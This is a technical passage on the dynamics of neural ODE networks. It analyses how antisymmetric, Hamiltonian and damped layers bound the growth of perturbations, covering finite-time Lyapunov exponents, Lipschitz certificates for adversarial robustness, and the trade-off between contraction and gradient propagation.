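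Another theorem in the paper covers W with rows (0, −c) and (c, 0) and activation slopes between 0 and 1. If c ≥ 2, no fixed quadratic measure of distance can be used to prove that the network contracts, despite the leak. This is consistent with the earlier bound on μ. The activation slopes can make a gap grow at a rate of up to c/2, and the leak lowers that rate by 1, so ordinary Euclidean distance is enough to prove contraction exactly when c < 2. The theorem does not show that trajectories separate. Contraction might still be provable with a measure that changes with time or with the state, and Kozachkov and colleagues leave open whether such a measure exists.

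They also found a sound use for antisymmetry. They built a larger network from many small contracting networks and, if all the small networks contract in the Euclidean norm, joined them with linear connections that satisfy L_ij = −L_jiᵀ. These connections act outside the activation functions, so they are not multiplied by the activation slopes, and they cancel from the symmetric part of the Jacobian. In Haber and Ruthotto's layers, the antisymmetric matrix is inside σ, so this cancellation is lost.

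### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

The size of Φ is a direct measure of growth, and dynamical systems theory usually expresses it as a rate. The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent for a starting state y(0) is

λ_max = (1/T) log ‖Φ(T)‖.

A small perturbation of that state grows by at most a factor of e^(λ_max T). The other singular values of Φ likewise give the exponents for the other principal directions of stretching. For the alternating oscillator at the origin, λ_max = (log 1,024)/23.6 ≈ 0.29. A linear antisymmetric flow has λ_max = 0 everywhere.

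The exponent is specific to one input, unlike a bound on L. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) stress in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* that the exponents can average zero over all inputs even when some are large and positive, and that these large exponents can make training fail. They also found that the inputs with the largest exponents form ridges. In a classifier, these ridges tend to follow the decision boundary, where the network has to separate neighbouring inputs.

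Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, applied this to neural ODEs. They trained two networks on 4,000 points of the double-moons problem, with tanh activation, T = 10 and Euler steps of 0.1. The first network uses the same right-hand side throughout, with two inner layers of five units. The second solves five simpler equations in turn, dy/dt = tanh(W_k y + b_k), each for two units of time. Neither network has antisymmetric weights or a conserved energy.

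In both networks, the ridge of large exponents nearly coincided with the decision boundary. On the ridge of the first network, both exponents were positive, so small gaps grew in every direction. In the second network, one exponent was positive and the other negative there, as at a saddle. A two-dimensional antisymmetric network could produce only the second pattern, because its flow preserves area. The exponents also showed that the flow first straightened the curved boundary between the crescents and later mainly moved the two classes farther apart. The largest exponents occurred over short intervals at the start.

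Kuehn and Wöhrer therefore penalized early growth. They added to the training loss the average over the data of

max{λ_max([0, T₁]), 0.05},

multiplied by a chosen strength. Exponents below the threshold of 0.05 incur no extra penalty, so over two units of time the network may stretch gaps by up to about 10% for free. The table summarizes their settings and results.

| Network | Strength | Penalized interval | Effect |
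|---|---|---|---|
| Constant right-hand side | 2 | 0 to 10 | Lower exponents almost everywhere, nearly the same class regions |
| Constant right-hand side | 2 | 0 to 2 | Wider low-confidence strip, central ridge gone |
| Five successive equations | 20 | 0 to 10 | No significant change in the boundary, slower training |
| Five successive equations | 20 | 0 to 6 | Wider low-confidence strip, central ridge blurred |

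Penalizing the whole interval mostly shortened the trajectories, and the output layer compensated by separating the classes at a smaller scale. The same effect leaves a certified radius unchanged when L and the leads shrink together. The penalty did not include the output layer, so we can infer little about the finished classifier from a lower exponent alone.

The early penalty changed the classifier itself, but the networks still separated the data. Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that the penalty improves adversarial robustness, but they report no accuracy under attack and no certified radius. Their evidence is a wider strip where the network's confidence stays between 0.4 and 0.6. A wider strip makes confident mistakes near the boundary rarer and may help to detect attacks, but it does not show that the boundary is farther from the data, as a larger radius would require.

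The penalty also takes a lot of computation, because its gradient requires computing Φ and differentiating it with respect to the weights. This computation grows with the square of T₁, so stopping at T₁ = 2 instead of 10 reduces it by a factor of about 25. Kuehn and Wöhrer leave images and other high-dimensional data to future work, but they expect that a few of the largest exponents would suffice there.

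### From a measured exponent to a proof

Like any sampled slope, the exponent at one input gives only a lower bound on L, so small exponents at many inputs do not prove robustness. Kuehn and Wöhrer similarly note that a positive exponent indicates chaos but does not prove it.

Even if the exponent is negative at every sampled input, a finite perturbation can grow by crossing a narrow region between the samples where the exponent is positive. For dy/dt = y − y³ with T = 10, the exponent is 1 at y(0) = 0 but is positive only for starting values within about 0.0013 of zero. On a grid of starting values ±0.005, ±0.015, ±0.025 and so on, every exponent is negative. Yet the solutions from 0.005 and −0.005 end up about 2 apart, 200 times their initial separation.

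For the same reason, the sensitivity norms between 1 and 11 that Galimberti and colleagues measured during training are no upper bound on L. They do prove one, namely

‖Φ(T, s)‖ ≤ √n e^(QT), with Q = m√n max(‖K‖²‖J‖),

where m is the largest slope of σ, n is the number of components of the state and the maximum runs over all depths. It suggests keeping the weights small, and they add a penalty on the norms of K and J for that purpose. As a certificate it is far too loose. For the ten pairs of oscillator blocks it allows a factor of about 10⁵⁸. The logarithmic norm, with the worst possible slopes of tanh at each moment, lowers this to 17 billion. The stretching at the origin is 1,024.

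To settle this for a given network, we need a bound on Φ for every starting state that an attacker could reach. Interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges of numbers and rounds them outwards, can provide one. The method starts with a ball around the input and computes a region that provably contains all trajectories from it. This region limits the arguments of σ at each time, and therefore the slopes in D. Solving dΦ/dt = Jac Φ simultaneously for all Jacobians within these limits gives the largest possible norm of Φ(T), which is a valid Lipschitz constant within the ball. This constant and the predicted class's lead over the other classes determine whether the prediction is certain to stay the same. If the result is too loose, using a smaller ball or dividing the ball into pieces narrows the ranges.

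For an antisymmetric network, a cheaper version needs only the slopes. If they all lie between d_min and d_max at a given time, the earlier argument gives

μ ≤ ½(d_max − d_min)‖A‖.

Suppose that ‖A‖ = 1 and T = 10, and that every argument of tanh provably stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The slopes then lie between 0.79 and 1, so μ is at most 0.11 and gaps grow by a factor of at most 2.9. Without the restriction on the arguments, the bound on this factor is e⁵, or about 148. The restriction is hard to prove because the ranges widen from step to step. The full calculation also becomes large, because Φ has over nine million entries when the state has as many components as a CIFAR-10 image.

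## Whether conserved energy and volume limit the growth of a perturbation

Imaginary eigenvalues do not limit how far a perturbation grows, but a conservation law might, because it constrains whole trajectories. A Hamiltonian flow with constant weights conserves its energy. This caps the distance between two outputs, but the cap does not depend on the size of the perturbation. Hamiltonian and antisymmetric flows both conserve volume, meaning that a region of starting states may change shape but keeps its size. As a result, every nonlinear flow map stretches some perturbations.

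### What a closed energy surface bounds

With tanh activations, constant weights and an invertible weight matrix K, the states with energy at most E form a bounded region that no trajectory leaves. So if two inputs lie in this region, their outputs are at most its diameter D apart.

For the energy H = log cosh y₁ + log cosh y₂, the level curve through (2, 0) is a rounded diamond with diameter D = 4. Two inputs that start 1 apart inside it end at most 4 apart, so the distance between them grows at most fourfold. The same limit allows 800-fold growth for two inputs that start 0.005 apart. The allowed growth factor increases without limit as the perturbation shrinks, so the diameter does not bound the Lipschitz constant L.

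The cap also cannot directly certify a useful classifier. It would guarantee a prediction only if it were smaller than the distance a state must move to change class. Since the cap applies to every pair of states in the region, the classifier would then have to give them all the same class.

### Phase drift

Galimberti and colleagues use this energy in their example of exploding gradients:

dy/dt = εJ tanh(y), where J has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

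Galimberti and colleagues prove that the period P of the closed orbits increases with the energy, so a state on a slightly larger orbit falls steadily behind its neighbour. Chang and colleagues, however, had expected gradients not to explode if the weights are constant and the state moves slowly, as is the case here for small ε.

To see why outer orbits take longer, write the state in polar coordinates, with distance ρ and angle θ. Its angular speed is

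ε [cos θ · tanh(ρ cos θ) + sin θ · tanh(ρ sin θ)] / ρ.

Both terms decrease as ρ grows, because tanh(u)/u decreases with u. An orbit of higher energy lies farther out at every angle, so it turns more slowly at every angle. For the orbit through (a, 0) the period is

P = (4/ε) ∫ dθ / √(1 − tanh²a · sin²θ), with the integral from 0 to π/2.

The resulting growth follows from describing a state by its energy E and its phase s, the fraction of the orbit that it has completed. If Y(E, s) is the state with these coordinates, then

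y(T) = Y(E, s + T/P(E)).

A small perturbation δ of y(0) changes the energy by ∇H(y(0))·δ. This shifts the final phase by −T P′(E)/P(E)² times the energy change. A full unit of phase takes the time P, so a phase shift moves the state by P times its velocity, and the velocity has length ε‖∇H(y(T))‖. For a perturbation along the energy gradient, the product of these factors is a growth of

εT · P′(E)/P(E) · ‖∇H(y(0))‖ · ‖∇H(y(T))‖.

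All other contributions to the sensitivity matrix Φ stay bounded, so the growth is linear in depth. The ratio P′/P does not depend on ε, so if the state moves ten times more slowly, the same growth just takes ten times as long.

After N full periods, Φ at the point (a, 0) has rows (1, 0) and (−Ng, 1), where g = tanh a · dP/da when ε = 1. This matrix is a shear, so a gap along y₁ keeps its y₁ component but gains a component along y₂, the direction of motion. The table gives the norm of Φ for three orbits.

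| Starting point | Period | Norm of Φ after 1 period | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 6.30 | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| (0.5, 0) | 6.67 | 1.40 | 7.0 |
| (2, 0) | 10.97 | 3.81 | 35.5 |

Near the origin, all orbits have nearly the same period, so the norm hardly rises. For the orbit through (2, 0), g is 3.54, and the norm rises by about 0.32 per unit of time. It takes 289 periods, or about 3,170 units of time, to reach 1,024, compared with 23.6 units for the oscillator with alternating stiffness.

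Galimberti and colleagues give a different argument that gradients explode. However small the initial gap γ, the two states eventually drift to opposite sides of the orbit, a distance D apart. The growth factor is then D/γ, which tends to infinity as γ tends to zero, but the time this takes also tends to infinity. For γ = 0.005 on the orbit through (2, 0), the periods differ by 0.018, and the states take about 300 periods to get half an orbit out of step. At a fixed depth the derivative is finite. In their simulation, which also uses γ = 0.005, the measured growth factors increase with depth and then level off, which is consistent with this account. Gradients do become arbitrarily large in a deep enough network, but far more slowly than "exploding" usually implies.

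### Exponential growth with constant weights

In two dimensions, a tanh network of this kind with constant weights has only closed orbits, so drift is the worst that can happen. With four dimensions the growth can be exponential, even though the energy is convex and its surfaces are closed. Let the energy be

H = s(q₁ + cq₂) + s(q₁ − cq₂) + s(p₁ + cp₂) + s(p₁ − cp₂), with c² = 1.25.

To keep the arithmetic exact, we replace tanh with the clipping function σ(z), which equals z between −1 and 1, −1 below that range and 1 above it. As before, s is the integral of σ.

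If p₂ and q₂ start at zero, they stay there, while q₁ and p₁ follow dq₁/dt = 2σ(p₁) and dp₁/dt = −2σ(q₁) around a closed orbit. A small gap in the other two components obeys

dq₂/dt = 2.5 σ′(p₁) p₂, dp₂/dt = −2.5 σ′(q₁) q₂.

Start the orbit at q₁ = p₁ = 1.25. The slope σ′(p₁) is 1 only while p₁ lies between −1 and 1. During that time σ(q₁) is at its limit, so p₁ moves at speed 2 and crosses the interval in one unit of time. This adds 2.5p₂ to q₂. Next q₁ crosses the same interval, also in one unit of time, which subtracts 2.5q₂ from p₂. For a gap (p₂, q₂) proportional to (2, −1), these two steps give

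(2, −1) → (2, 4) → (−8, 4).

Each half orbit makes the gap four times as long and reverses its direction. Half an orbit takes 2.5 units of time, so after five half orbits, at T = 12.5, the gap has grown by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024. With tanh instead of clipping, the growth factor per half orbit approaches 4 for large orbits.

Each of the two steps is a shear, and a single shear stretches the gap between two states only in proportion to how long it lasts. When shears in different directions alternate, their effects multiply. Tapley builds the layers of his symplectic networks from shears because one Euler step solves their equations exactly. He mentions a suggestion that conserved volume makes training more stable, but warns that gradients in these networks could still explode. He therefore recommends a penalty on the squared weights, which he justifies by proving that layers that each change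 the state very little are always enough for a good approximation. But such a network may need many more layers, and many small stretches can compound to the same total growth as a few large ones.

The orbit in the example is exceptional, since trajectories elsewhere may separate slowly. In a chaotic Hamiltonian system, however, trajectories typically separate exponentially over a large part of the energy surface. For example, the motion of a frictionless double pendulum at high energies soon becomes unpredictable, although its energy never changes. The cap D still applies in such a system, but a gap reaches that size quickly. At the rate of the four-dimensional example, a gap of 0.005 would grow 800-fold in about 12 units of time, whereas phase drift would take about 3,300.

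### Singular values in pairs

The singular values of Φ are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. For the standard J they come in pairs σ and 1/σ, where σ is a singular value, not the activation function. The symplectic condition gives Φ⁻¹ = J⁻¹ΦᵀJ, and the standard J is orthogonal, so Φ⁻¹ has the same singular values as Φ. The singular values of Φ⁻¹ are also the reciprocals of those of Φ, so taking reciprocals leaves the list unchanged. Each value above 1 is therefore paired with its reciprocal below 1, and the number of values equal to 1 is even because the state has an even number of components.

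Wherever the flow shrinks perturbations in one direction, it stretches them by the same factor in another. At least half of the singular values are therefore 1 or larger, which implies the lower bound ‖Φ‖ ≥ 1 that keeps gradients from vanishing. In the phase-drift example, the singular values after one period from (2, 0) are 3.81 and 0.26.

Random noise does not shrink on average. If a small perturbation is equally likely to point in any direction, Φ multiplies its mean squared length by the average of the squared singular values. For a pair σ and 1/σ, this average is (σ² + 1/σ²)/2, which is at least 1. Over one period starting from (2, 0), the root-mean-square length grows by a factor of 2.7.

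Other constant, invertible choices of J give paired singular values only after a suitable change of coordinates. In the original coordinates, the only guarantee is that the product of the singular values is 1. This weaker condition would allow the values 8, ½, ½ and ½, for example, which the standard J rules out.

### Why a nonlinear conservative flow must stretch something

The product is 1 because the flow conserves volume. Liouville's theorem describes how the determinant of Φ changes:

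d(det Φ)/dt = tr(Jac) · det Φ.

The trace of the Jacobian is the divergence of the right-hand side f. In an antisymmetric network the Jacobian is DA, and its diagonal entries d_i a_ii are zero because A has a zero diagonal. In a Hamiltonian network it is JS, where S = KᵀDK is symmetric. A matrix has the same trace as its transpose, so

tr(JS) = tr(SJᵀ) = −tr(SJ) = −tr(JS),

which is possible only if the trace is zero. This holds for any antisymmetric J that does not depend on the state, even if J and the weights change with depth. If J depends on the state, its derivatives add terms that need not cancel.

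The flow map of a volume-preserving flow must increase the distance between some pairs of points, measured in any fixed norm, unless it preserves all distances. In that case the map is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant shift.

For the proof, take the closed ball of radius r around any state x. Since F does not increase distances, the image of this ball lies inside the closed ball of radius r around F(x), and the two have equal volumes. The image is closed, so if it missed a point of the second ball, it would also miss a small region around that point, and its volume would be too small. So F maps each ball onto a ball of equal radius.

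Suppose that F brings two states x and y closer together, from a distance r to a smaller distance r′. Then F(y) lies in the ball of radius r′ around F(x). By the previous step, F maps the ball of radius r′ around x onto that ball, so it maps some state z within r′ of x to F(y). Since y is farther than r′ from x, z and y are different states. But a flow never carries two different states to the same point, so F cannot bring any two states closer and must preserve all distances. By the Mazur–Ulam theorem, a distance-preserving map of a normed space onto itself is affine, so F is affine.

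Changing the norm therefore does not help here, although it can help prove contraction in a damped network. The proof is shorter for the Euclidean norm, because if no singular value exceeds 1 and their product is 1, all of them equal 1.

A conservative flow with a linear read-out therefore either is a linear classifier or has L > 1. Ehrhardt and colleagues treat non-expansive networks and Hamiltonian networks as examples of two separate notions of stability. By this theorem, a flow map can satisfy both only if it is affine. Linear antisymmetric flows, which are isometries, satisfy both.

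The theorem concerns the map from y(0) to y(T), so it may not apply at particular times even when the right-hand side is nonlinear. For instance, if all orbits had the same period, the flow map after one period would be the identity, which is affine. With constant weights, however, the flow map cannot stay affine over any time interval unless f is affine.

Semi-implicit Euler layers also preserve volume, so the same conclusion applies to them. Forward Euler layers do worse because they expand volume unless all the Jacobian's eigenvalues are zero. The eigenvalues come in pairs ±iλ, and each pair multiplies the volume by 1 + h²λ². A layer that expands volume must stretch some perturbation, even when the network is linear.

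The theorem covers the entire state, but a classifier may use only part of it. Galimberti and colleagues, for example, append zeros to the two input features in their experiments, so the starting states fill only a plane in a four-dimensional space. The read-out may also ignore some components. With the energy H = log cosh q, q stays constant and dp/dt = −tanh q. If q starts at the input x and p starts at 0, reading out p at T = 1 gives −tanh x. This output is nonlinear and has L = 1, while Φ at the origin has norm 1.62. The flow stretches some perturbations, but the chosen input and output do not expose them. No known conservative classifier enforces such an arrangement by design, which would require a constraint beyond conservation.

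### Upper bounds above 1

A network with a Lipschitz constant L above 1 can still have a certificate if L has a proven upper bound and the top class score is far enough above the others. The theorem also doesn't imply any minimum amount of stretching. In the phase-drift example with εT = 0.1, L is at most about 1.05.

For a state with n components and activation slopes up to m, the bound by Galimberti and colleagues is √n e^(QT), with Q = m√n max(‖K‖²‖J‖). Both factors of √n are avoidable. One enters because they bound the diagonal matrix D by the lengths of its columns, although the norm of a diagonal matrix is simply its largest absolute entry. The other enters because they apply Grönwall's inequality to each column of Φ and then combine the columns. Applying the inequality to the whole matrix gives

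‖Φ(T)‖ ≤ exp(m max(‖K‖²‖J‖) T).

For n = 16 and all other constants equal to 1, the original bound is about 218 and the direct bound is about 2.7. For n = 3,072, the number of components in a CIFAR-10 image, the original bound rises to about 6.5 × 10²⁵, while the direct bound stays at about 2.7.

The logarithmic norm halves the exponent, as it does for antisymmetric networks, by the same argument with S in place of D. The eigenvalues of S lie between 0 and m‖K‖², so the growth rate is at most m‖K‖²‖J‖/2. With constants of 1, the bound falls to e^½, or about 1.65.

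These bounds hold for the exact flow. With semi-implicit Euler and the standard J, each layer consists of two shears. If a = hm‖K_q‖², the norm of the shear that updates p is at most

(a + √(a² + 4))/2 ≤ e^(a/2),

and the shear that updates q obeys the same bound with K_p. Multiplying over all layers gives L ≤ exp(m‖K‖²T), where ‖K‖ is the largest norm of any block K_p or K_q. This is a valid Lipschitz bound that needs only the weights.

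The weakness of this bound is that it grows exponentially with ‖K‖²T. To guarantee L ≤ 2 with tanh and T = 4, every block must have a norm of at most 0.42. Galimberti and colleagues add a penalty on ‖K‖ and ‖J‖ to the training loss, which encourages small norms, but a certificate would require a hard limit or a check of the trained weights. Small weights also keep the flow close to the identity, so a strict limit reduces what the network can compute.

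### What verifying a trained network could add

A certificate for one image needs to cover only the states near it, and conserved energy can help with this. If the highest energy in a ball of inputs is E, no trajectory from the ball exceeds E as long as the weights stay constant. For tanh, log cosh z_i ≤ E implies that every slope 1/cosh²z_i is at least e^(−2E).

To use this, work with z = Ky + b, which obeys dz/dt = KJKᵀ tanh(z). The matrix KJKᵀ is antisymmetric, so a gap in z grows at most by the factor

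exp(½(1 − e^(−2E)) ‖KJKᵀ‖ T).

Converting from y to z and back multiplies this by at most ‖K‖‖K⁻¹‖. In the phase-drift example with ε = 1 and T = 6.3, the factor for all inputs within 0.2 of the origin is 1.13, compared with 23 if the slopes may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The conservation law gives an enclosure for the whole flow, so this calculation does not have to enclose the trajectories step by step, as interval arithmetic does.

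The advantage is limited to low energies. At the energy of the point (2, 0), the smallest possible slope is 0.07, and the exponent is only 7% smaller than without the energy argument. When the weights change, the energy changes too, so the calculation must start again from the region the states can have reached. A layered network conserves energy only approximately, so a proof would also need a bound on the error.

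Local verification cannot restore L ≤ 1, because the impossibility proof applies inside any ball. If the flow map did not increase distances there, it would be affine on a smaller ball around the centre. But a prediction depends only on certain directions of the final state. The score of class k minus that of class i has gradient Φᵀ(w_k − w_i) with respect to the initial state, where w_k and w_i are the read-out weights. This gradient can be much shorter than its upper bound, ‖Φ‖‖w_k − w_i‖. After ten periods from (2, 0), the norm of Φ is 35.5, but the gradient of the final y₁ has length 1 because the drift is entirely along y₂.

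However, the gradient at a single input is not enough to certify a reading of y₁. For a start at (2.05, 0) and the same final time, the state lags by about 1.8 units of time and is moving in a different direction, and the gradient of y₁ is longer than 30. A certificate would therefore need a bound on Φᵀ(w_k − w_i) over the whole ball of inputs, and here a ball of radius 0.05 already includes the input with this steep gradient.

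## How much damping a certificate needs and what it costs

Conservative networks have finite Lipschitz bounds, but these grow exponentially with depth. Damping can cancel that growth, whether it is applied inside the activation function, on the energy gradient or outside the activation function. In each case the network has L ≤ 1 if the damping coefficient γ is large enough to keep the logarithmic norm μ at or below zero at every state. The required γ depends strongly on the placement.

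### Damping inside the activation

Haber and Ruthotto's damped layers and SONet both follow

dy/dt = σ((A − γI)y + b),

with Jacobian D(A − γI). The stability theorem of Huang and colleagues asks only for a small positive γ. Contraction in the Euclidean norm asks for more, as a two-dimensional case shows. Let A have rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and let d₁ and d₂ be the two activation slopes. The symmetric part of the Jacobian has diagonal entries −γd₁ and −γd₂ and off-diagonal entries (d₂ − d₁)/2. Its trace is negative, so both eigenvalues are negative exactly when the determinant is positive. This requires γ²d₁d₂ > (d₁ − d₂)²/4, or

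γ > |d₁ − d₂| / (2√(d₁d₂)).

Suppose one tanh unit has argument 0, where the slope is 1. If the other unit's argument is 1, γ must exceed 0.45. This threshold rises to 1.75 for an argument of 2, 5.0 for 3 and 37 for 5, because a saturated unit receives almost no damping.

Because A − γI is invertible, every pair of arguments to the two units occurs at some state, and no γ is large enough to certify contraction on the whole plane. Changing the norm does not help, because far from the origin, where both units saturate, neighbouring states move at almost the same constant velocity. The distance between them stays nearly constant for longer the farther out they start, so no single contraction rate holds for all of them.

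A guarantee for a bounded region is still possible. The analysis of SONet showed that, with constant weights and no bias, the sum of log cosh u_i never increases, where u = (A − γI)y. If this sum starts at or below log cosh 1, u₁ and u₂ both stay between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.45 is enough. This covers all starting states within 0.84 of the origin, and the distance between any two trajectories that start there never grows.

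### Damping on the energy gradient

The contractive Hamiltonian network follows dy/dt = (J − γI)∇H(y). Its Jacobian is (J − γI)S, where the Hessian S of the energy has eigenvalues between c₁ and c₂. To find the smallest sufficient γ, take a gap δ of length 1 and let c = δᵀSδ be the curvature of the energy in its direction. Split Sδ into cδ and a remainder e perpendicular to δ. Since δᵀJδ = 0, only the remainder can make the gap grow, and the growth rate is

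δᵀ(J − γI)Sδ = δᵀJe − γc ≤ ‖J‖‖e‖ − γc.

The bounds on the eigenvalues limit the remainder. The matrix (S − c₁I)(c₂I − S) has no negative eigenvalues, and multiplying it by δ on both sides gives

‖e‖² ≤ (c − c₁)(c₂ − c).

The gap therefore shrinks if γ/‖J‖ exceeds √((c − c₁)(c₂ − c)) / c for every c between c₁ and c₂. This expression is largest at c = 2c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂). With r = c₂/c₁, the condition becomes

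γ/‖J‖ > (r − 1) / (2√r).

The theorem of Zakwan and colleagues gives the same threshold in the limit ε → 0. The threshold is 0.35 for r = 2, 0.75 for r = 4, 1.4 for r = 10 and 5.0 for r = 100.

The formula also applies to the previous placement of the damping, in any number of dimensions. The transpose of D(A − γI) is (−A − γI)D, which has the same symmetric part and the form (J − γI)S, with J = −A and S = D. Here r is the ratio of the largest slope to the smallest. In two dimensions the formula gives the exact condition above, so it cannot be improved when only r is known. The term ½κ‖y‖² in the Hamiltonian network's energy keeps r finite, but the slopes of tanh can be arbitrarily close to zero, so r has no upper limit in the previous placement.

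The MNIST networks of Zakwan and colleagues used κ = 0.0004 and no other quadratic term. If m is the largest activation slope and m‖K‖² = 1, the curvature lies between 0.0004 and 1.0004, so r is 2,501 and γ must be about 25 times ‖J‖. With the standard J, the velocity is then only 2.3 degrees from the direction of steepest descent. The network is Hamiltonian in form, but its flow descends the energy surface with almost no rotation. A larger κ reduces the damping required but makes the flow more linear. At κ = 1, the threshold for γ falls to 0.35 times ‖J‖, and the quadratic term supplies at least half of the curvature in every direction.

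Zakwan and colleagues do not state which γ their trained networks reached, but their other figures give a lower limit for the network that separated two concentric circles. With κ = 0.04, the norm of its sensitivity matrix fell to 0.32 within a total time of 0.01. That drop in 16 Euler layers requires γc₂ to be about 110 or more. A smaller c₂ requires a larger γ to reach this product, and a larger c₂ raises the contraction threshold. So if J was standard and γ met the theorem's condition at that point in training, γ must have been above 8.

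### Damping outside the activation

The third placement leaves the activation function alone:

dy/dt = σ(Ay + b) − γy.

Its Jacobian is DA − γI. Without the damping, μ is at most m‖A‖/2, as for any antisymmetric network, and the term −γI lowers it by γ:

μ ≤ m‖A‖/2 − γ.

So γ > m‖A‖/2 is sufficient at every state and for any biases. Saturation does not weaken this damping, because the activation's slope does not multiply the term −γy. The leak in Kozachkov and colleagues' recurrent networks is damping of this kind, with γ = 1. The table compares placements of the damping for tanh, with ‖A‖ = ‖J‖ = 1.

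| Placement | Threshold for γ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the activation | None is sufficient | The smallest slope can be arbitrarily close to 0 |
| On the energy gradient, κ = 0.0004, ‖K‖ = 1 | 25 | The energy is almost flat in some places |
| On the energy gradient, κ = 1, ‖K‖ = 1 | 0.35 | The curvature lies between 1 and 2 |
| Outside the activation | 0.5 | The damping does not depend on the slopes |

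The bound gives a certificate directly. Take ‖A‖ = m = 1, γ = 0.6 and T = 10. Then μ is at most −0.1 and

L ≤ e^(−0.1 · 10) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37.

Without damping, the same calculation gives L ≤ e⁵, or about 148. Suppose an input's predicted class leads every other class by 0.5, and the read-out weights of any two classes are √2 apart. The certified radius is then

0.5 / (0.37 · √2) ≈ 0.96

with damping and 0.5/(148 · √2) ≈ 0.0024 without it. The small γ that steadies forward Euler, 0.05 for a rotation of frequency 1 and step size 0.1, would lower the bound on L only from 148 to 90.

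### Damping also shrinks the margin

The comparison between 0.96 and 0.0024 assumes that both networks have a lead of 0.5. If damping is added to a finished network, the lead shrinks too. With no biases and small states, tanh is almost linear, and the term −γy multiplies every final state by e^(−γT) = e^(−6). The lead of 0.5 falls to 0.0012, and the certified radius is

0.0012 / (0.37 · √2) ≈ 0.0024,

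the same as before. For this nearly linear network, both certificates are far too cautious. Its undamped flow is almost a rotation, so the true radius is close to 0.5/√2, or 0.35, with or without damping.

The determinant shows how much shrinkage is unavoidable. The trace of DA − γI is −nγ for a state with n components, so det Φ(T) = e^(−nγT). The geometric mean of the singular values of Φ is therefore exactly e^(−γT) for every input, whatever the weights. Dividing the bound on L by this mean gives

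e^((m‖A‖/2 − γ)T) / e^(−γT) = e^(m‖A‖T/2),

which does not contain γ. In the example this ratio is 148. Damping lowers the worst-case bound and the typical size of a gap by the same factor, and only a smaller ‖A‖T brings the two closer together.

Training may still make the damping useful. At γ = 0.6 and ‖A‖ = 1, gaps in different directions can shrink at any rate between 0.1 and 1.1, so after ten units of time a gap can keep as much as 37% of its length or as little as 0.002%. A network gains a larger certified radius if it places the class differences in the slowly shrinking directions and the nuisance variation in the others. With L ≤ 0.37, a lead of 0.5 certifies a ball of radius 0.96 around each input. Balls around inputs of different classes cannot overlap, so this lead is possible only if those inputs are at least 1.92 apart.

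### Discretizing a damped network

The certificate so far holds for the exact flow. A forward Euler layer for the third placement has the derivative (1 − hγ)I + hDA. As long as hγ ≤ 1, the square of its norm is at most

(1 − hγ)² + h(1 − hγ)m‖A‖ + h²m²‖A‖².

For γ = 0.6 and h = 0.1 this is 0.988, and 100 layers have L ≤ 0.54. The discretization raises the bound from 0.37 to 0.54 and reduces the certified radius from 0.96 to 0.66. The expression exceeds 1 for steps longer than 0.26. More damping permits longer steps, but at γ = h = 1 the term (1 − hγ)y is zero. The layer then becomes σ(Ay + b), which has no residual connection, and gradients vanish easily in such layers.

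Damping on the energy gradient is more delicate because γ can be so large. Take κ = 0.0004, m‖K‖² = 1, the standard J and h = 0.1, the step size of the MNIST networks. Write the Hessian as βI + X, as in the proof of the contraction theorem, so that ‖X‖ ≤ αβ. The norm of the Euler layer's derivative is then at most

√((1 − hβγ)² + h²β²) + hαβ√(γ² + 1).

| γ | Bound on the growth per layer | Bound on L over 12 layers |
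|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.051 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.005 | 1.06 |
| 25 | 1.506 | 137 |

Contraction of the exact flow requires γ = 25, but at that value the layer overshoots. With K = I and no biases, a small gap near the origin changes direction and grows 1.5 times longer in each layer, or by a factor of 134 over 12 layers. Weaker damping, with γ = 10, does not make the exact flow contract but gives the discretized network a far better bound. No γ brings the bound down to 1 at this step size. Reaching 1 requires either a step of at most 0.031 with γ near 43, or a κ about eleven times larger. Zakwan and colleagues do not state γ or the norms of the trained weights, so their paper does not show whether their MNIST layers contract.

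Implicit Euler preserves contraction at any step size. Its layer solves y_{j+1} = y_j + h f(y_{j+1}). If μ is at most −ν everywhere, the new gap δ′ and the old gap δ satisfy

‖δ′‖² ≤ ‖δ′‖‖δ‖ − hν‖δ′‖², and hence ‖δ′‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ / (1 + hν).

For ν = 0.1, ten layers with h = 1 have L ≤ 0.39, almost as good as the exact flow. But each layer requires solving a nonlinear system, and a certificate has to account for the error in that solution.

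### Gradients against contraction

Since Φ(T, s) carries both perturbations and gradients, a guarantee for one constrains the other. A Hamiltonian network with a fixed J has ‖Φ(T, s)‖ ≥ 1 at every depth. A network with μ ≤ −ν has

‖Φ(T, s)‖ ≤ e^(−ν(T − s)).

For positive ν, no network can satisfy both conditions at any s before T. Measuring contraction in a different norm can delay the conflict by allowing a constant C in front of the exponential, but C times the exponential still falls below 1 once the network is deep enough.

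This matters more as depth increases. At ν = 0.1, a gradient that passes back through 10 units of time can keep up to 37% of its length. Reading an MNIST image pixel by pixel takes 784 steps, or 78.4 units of time at h = 0.1, so the gradient for the first pixel keeps at most 0.04% of its length, even in the most favourable direction. With γ = 0.6, the geometric mean of the fraction kept over all directions is about 4 × 10⁻²¹.

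A short horizon reduces the conflict. If ‖A‖T is 1 instead of 10, the undamped network already has L ≤ 1.65, and with a lead of 0.5 its certified radius is 0.21. Enough damping to reach L ≤ 1 multiplies the mean singular value by only 0.61. But a flow this short can rotate the state by at most about 57 degrees, so most of the computation must happen in other layers. A second compromise is to use a small rate, with νT near 1. This preserves gradients in the slowest direction, but γ must still offset m‖A‖/2, so the mean shrinkage remains at least e^(−m‖A‖T/2).

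### Learned damping in graph networks

Another option is to let training decide how much energy to remove. Heilig, Gravina and colleagues (2024), in *Port-Hamiltonian Architectural Bias for Long-Range Propagation in Deep Graph Networks*, gave each node a position q and a momentum p and added two learned terms to Hamilton's equations:

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − R(q) ∂H/∂p + F(q, t), dq/dt = ∂H/∂p.

R is a diagonal damping matrix and F is an external force. In most versions, a ReLU keeps the entries of R nonnegative. One version does not constrain their sign, so the network can also learn to add energy.

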